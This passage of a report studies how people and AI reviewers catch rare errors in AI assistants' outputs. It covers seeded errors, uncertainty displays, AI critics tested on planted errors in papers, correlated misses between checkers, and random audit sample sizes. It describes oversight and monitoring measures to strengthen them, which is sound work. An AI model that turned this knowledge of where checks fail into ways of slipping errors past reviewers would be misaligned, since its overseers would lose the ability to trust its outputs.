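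An explanation that makes reviewers more likely to accept both wrong and correct outputs can still be useful when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer checks 500 summaries, ten of them wrong, and an explanation raises the chance of accepting each one by the same number of percentage points. On average, the reviewer raises 49 fewer false alarms for each additional error missed. This helps if a missed error does less harm than 49 false alarms, but the reviewer is no better at finding errors.

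Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and Fok and Weld argue that explanations help when they reduce the work of checking. For example, a link to the right line in the accounts makes checking easier, while a paragraph of plausible reasons gives the reviewer more to read. A 2024 meta-analysis cited by Vicente and Matute found that explanations had no significant effect overall on the joint performance of people and AI, but such an average can hide a difference between these two kinds of explanation.

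*HoT* (2025) tested a format that is closer to a source link. A language model highlighted the facts in a question and marked where its answer used them. Each of 63 students checked ten answers to arithmetic or reading problems. The highlights made checking faster but also tended to make people believe an answer was right. A reader can see that the model used a fact from the question without noticing that it used the fact wrongly.

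People checking an AI's output also need to see which claim each source supports. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, customer reviews at first appeared without the restaurant's name. In about 60% of the false alarms in this condition, the AI reviewers cited trouble telling which restaurant a review was about. Adding the names removed that complaint and cut false alarms sharply, though some remained. Likewise, the interface that linked a list of requirements to a web agent's log reduced false alarms but not missed errors.

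### Marking doubtful passages

If an assistant shows where it is unsure, a reviewer can check those passages first. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared three ways of showing uncertainty, using measures from a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues of how people respond to hedged answers. After exclusions, 192 people judged eight answers to difficult medical questions. Half the answers were wrong, and participants could follow links or search the web.

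| Uncertainty display | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 17% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 45% | 23% | 62% |
| A score for each argument | 48% | 18% | 65% |
| Each word shaded by its uncertainty | 43% | 11% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy or changed the time people took. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often overall, which looks like a shift in the criterion. Calculated from the shares in the table, sensitivity (d′) was about 0.9 without a display and 1.0 with shading, while the criterion (c) rose from 0.5 to 0.7.

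When people saw a score for each argument, they opened a linked source for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% when no scores were displayed, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Their accuracy did not improve, so the scores seem to have replaced some checking instead of directing it.

*SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked any text that isn't highlighted. Like semantic entropy, the method gives low uncertainty scores to errors that a model repeats every time it answers, so these errors would not be highlighted.

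Highlighting can help when it falls on the error. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an AI search tool reported an implausibly small cargo space for a large car. People rarely asked a follow-up question when the figure had no highlighting, but were more likely to when its colour marked it as uncertain. They rated the search experience 3.9 with uncertain figures highlighted and 4.2 without, so a useful warning may make a product less pleasant to use.

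The wording of a hedge can have a much larger effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began in different ways:

| Opening words | Share of cases in which people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

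People rejected nearly every answer that carried the strongest hedge, which is useful only if most of those answers are wrong. With a usually reliable assistant, most of the rejected answers would be correct, so the hedge has the same drawback as withholding doubtful answers.

### Seeded errors

Seeded errors can give reviewers a financial reason to pay attention, but even without a bonus they might help by making errors less rare. Airport security scanners do this by inserting artificial pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Wolfe and colleagues studied a different method, which alternates long stretches of rare targets with short bursts in which targets are frequent and people get feedback. Both methods aim to stop people from becoming too reluctant to report a target.

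The trade-off follows from signal detection theory. Suppose an employer adds 50 seeded errors to the 500 summaries, which raises the share of wrong ones from 2% to about 11%. In the visual search experiment described earlier, a fivefold change in how often targets appeared moved the criterion by about half a unit. If the same shift happened here, with no change in sensitivity, the lenient reviewer's results on the original 500 summaries would be:

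| | Without seeds | With 50 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors caught | 6 of 10 | About 8 of 10 |
| False alarms | 49 of 490 | About 107 of 490 |
| Summaries to check | 500 | 550 |

The reviewer would catch about two more real errors but raise 58 more false alarms. At three minutes a check, reading the seeds would add two and a half hours, not counting the time needed to deal with the additional objections. That may be worthwhile when checking drug doses but not meeting notes.

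The gain lasts only while reviewers still expect errors. In the gauge-monitoring experiments, people whose automation varied in reliability kept catching most failures throughout the session, but the reliability never stopped varying. Those results support planting errors regularly more than they support a single training session. To find out how quickly the benefit fades, an employer would have to stop planting errors and measure how many real ones reviewers catch afterwards.

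It would also have to check whether reviewers had learned to recognise the seeds. One sign would be that reviewers caught a high proportion of the seeds, but an audit of the other outputs found many errors they had missed. If the employer can't alter the assistant's outputs, *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* suggests adding real tasks on which the assistant fails, although this changes the mix of work that reviewers see.

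Seeded errors also let an employer measure a reviewer's detection rate, because the employer knows how many there are. Labelling companies already use questions with known answers to screen workers and decide how much weight to give their labels. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 45% to 74%, much narrower than the interval from ten real errors. The estimate applies to real errors only if they are as hard to find as the seeded ones.

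### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read every output, and doing so takes the same resources however rare errors are. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues described an early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT, which wrote critiques of computer code to help people find faults. In more recent tests, researchers have planted errors in scientific papers and counted how many of the errors AI reviewers found.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Some were false statements, while others were gaps left by deleting an important sentence. The results for six of the systems he tested were:

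| AI reviewer | Planted errors caught | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high reasoning) | 71 of 100 | 512 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 of 100 | 356 |
| Refine.ink | 57 of 100 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (thinking) | 52 of 100 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 of 100 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 of 100 | 125 |

The systems that caught more errors also made more comments, so they may have caught more partly because they raised more objections, not because they were better at telling right from wrong. Litvak did not check whether the other comments were correct, and some may have identified real faults in the original papers. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper. The AI review cost 30 cents, but at two minutes a comment, an author would need about an hour and 42 minutes to consider them all.

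Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Adding different systems exposed more errors, but running the same model three times didn't. Litvak used an AI to match comments with planted errors and checked only some of the matches by hand, so small differences between systems may not mean much.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, measured both missed errors and mistaken flags. They used GPT-5 to build a checker that looked for objective mistakes in AI research papers and then discarded doubtful flags in a second pass. It caught 60% of 90 errors they had planted. In a separate set of 60 published papers, it flagged 316 possible mistakes, and the researchers confirmed 263 (83%) of them. Because they were judging their own checker, an independent panel might have confirmed fewer.

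That share would fall if errors were rarer. In those 60 papers, the checker raised about 4.4 correct flags and 0.9 mistaken ones per paper. If papers contained a tenth as many errors and the number of mistaken flags stayed the same, only about a third of its flags would be correct.

AI reviewers can also raise many false alarms, as some did in the restaurant experiment. Chen and colleagues found that each increase in the detail of the recommender's account raised the odds of a false alarm by about 44% on average. An employer should therefore test an AI reviewer on correct outputs as well as planted errors.

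### When two checkers miss the same errors

A second checker helps only with errors that the first one misses. If p is the error rate and H₁ is the first checker's detection rate, the escape rate after both checks is

p × (1 − H₁) × share of the remaining errors that the second checker also misses

Suppose a person and an AI reviewer each catch 60% of the ten errors in 500 summaries and wrongly flag 10% of the 490 correct ones. Every summary goes to both, and a flag from either one stops it:

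| | Errors that escape | Escape rate | Correct summaries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 4 | 0.8% | 49 |
| Two checkers with independent misses and false alarms | 1.6 | 0.32% | About 93 |
| Two checkers halfway between independent and identical | 2.8 | 0.56% | About 71 |
| Two checkers with identical misses and false alarms | 4 | 0.8% | 49 |

The second checker removes 60% of the errors that the first one left if the two miss errors independently, but none if they miss the same errors. Its detection rate in a separate test would look equally good in both cases. Independent checkers also raise false alarms on different summaries, so together they wrongly flag more of them.

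Adding an AI reviewer could make the person less careful. If each of them catches six out of ten errors and the person stops checking altogether, four errors would get through, as many as when the person checked alone. If the AI reviewer caught fewer than 60% of errors, more could get through than when the person checked alone.

In practice, checkers tend to miss some of the same errors because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment with 27 independently written versions of a program. In a million tests, the versions failed together substantially more often than they would have by chance. The AI reviewers in Litvak's test showed the same pattern. Seven of the 100 errors escaped all 11 listed systems. If the systems' misses had been independent, the chance of even one error escaping them all would have been about 1.5%.

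Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure this overlap by having clinicians and a model diagnose the same cases separately. In their hypothetical example, the clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of 1,000 cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.71% of cases. In the example, both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many, so the hospital can't count on the model to catch everything its clinicians miss.

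A person and an AI may complement each other better than two AI models do. Amoei and colleagues cite a study of 2,133 case descriptions in which the models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled physicians' errors. But this advantage can disappear if one sees the other's answer. In an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, an AI included all the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. Having the person decide first therefore keeps both answers independent only if the AI doesn't see that decision.

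### Random audits

A random audit means checking a random sample of outputs thoroughly, whether or not they look suspicious. An employer can use it to estimate how often the assistant is wrong, but it finds only the errors in the sample. An audit of 50 of the 500 summaries would find one of the ten errors on average, with about a 35% chance of finding none.

The sample size needed to estimate an error rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is approximately

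n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For an assistant that is wrong about 2% of the time, and an auditor who takes three minutes per output:

| Purpose of the audit | Outputs to check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the rate to within 1 percentage point | 753 | 38 hours |
| Estimate the rate to within half a point | 3,012 | 151 hours |
| Have an 80% chance of showing that an update cut the rate from 2% to 1% | About 2,300 from each version | 115 hours per version |

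Amoei and colleagues suggest auditing about 1,000 cases if serious harm occurs in 1% of them, which would turn up ten harmful cases on average. This is enough to detect a problem but not to measure its rate precisely. If the audit finds exactly ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Measuring how often two checkers fail together requires even more cases. Amoei and colleagues would accept a pair that fails together no more than 1.2 times as often as it would by chance, but at the error rates in their example, a pair whose errors are independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

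These calculations assume that the auditor makes no mistakes. If the true error rate were 2%, an auditor who caught only 80% of the errors would estimate it at 1.6%. If the same auditor also wrongly flagged 1% of correct outputs, the estimate would rise to 2.6%. Rechecking every flagged output would remove the false alarms but not recover the missed errors.

To measure how well reviewers perform, the audit should sample outputs before review and record what the reviewer decides about each one. This gives the error rate, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Sampling only approved outputs gives the escape rate, but can't show whether a low rate means that the assistant makes few errors or that the reviewers catch most of them.

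An audit also shouldn't replace checks on outputs known to be risky. Amoei and colleagues recommend that reviewers concentrate on cases with warning signs, such as unsupported citations or unusual patients, instead of checking a fixed share of cases. This catches more errors per hour if the signs predict errors, but reviewers can use a random sample to estimate how many errors occur in cases without warning signs.

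### Whether the trials used rare errors

Few of these remedies have faced the problem of a reviewer who sees one error in a hundred outputs or fewer:

| Remedy | Errors in the trials | Likely effect of rarer errors |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Vicente and Matute: 17% of labels | People may stop taking the warning seriously |
| Deciding first and other forcing | Buçinca and colleagues: 25% of suggestions; Ghosh and colleagues: 60% of drafts | Any loss when the AI is right matters more |
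| Explanations | Bansal, Wu and colleagues: an AI about as accurate as the participants | Accepting more of everything avoids more false alarms for each missed error |
| Marked uncertainty | *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*: 50% of answers | A larger share of the marked passages is correct |
| Seeded errors | Rare targets in visual search, but not in AI text | The seeds keep errors fairly frequent |
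| AI reviewers | Litvak: ten planted errors in every paper; Bianchi and colleagues: six | The detection rate may hold, but more of the flags are mistaken |
| Random audits | Calculations only | The sample has to grow |

Warnings, cognitive forcing and uncertainty displays only work if a person stays attentive, so their trial results are the least safe to apply to a very reliable assistant. AI reviewers don't have lapses of attention, but a person still has to judge what they flag, and that person faces the same base-rate problem as any other reviewer. Audits remain informative when errors are rare, provided the employer can afford to check a large enough sample.

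Comparing remedies at a 1% error rate would take even more checking than estimating a single detection rate. To have an 80% chance of finding a rise in the detection rate from 50% to 70%, researchers would need about 90 errors in each group, which means about 9,000 outputs per group. Anthropic's test of permission prompts suggests a less demanding design, where each tester is shown a single planted error. Researchers could randomly assign testers to different remedies and plant the error only after a long run of correct outputs.
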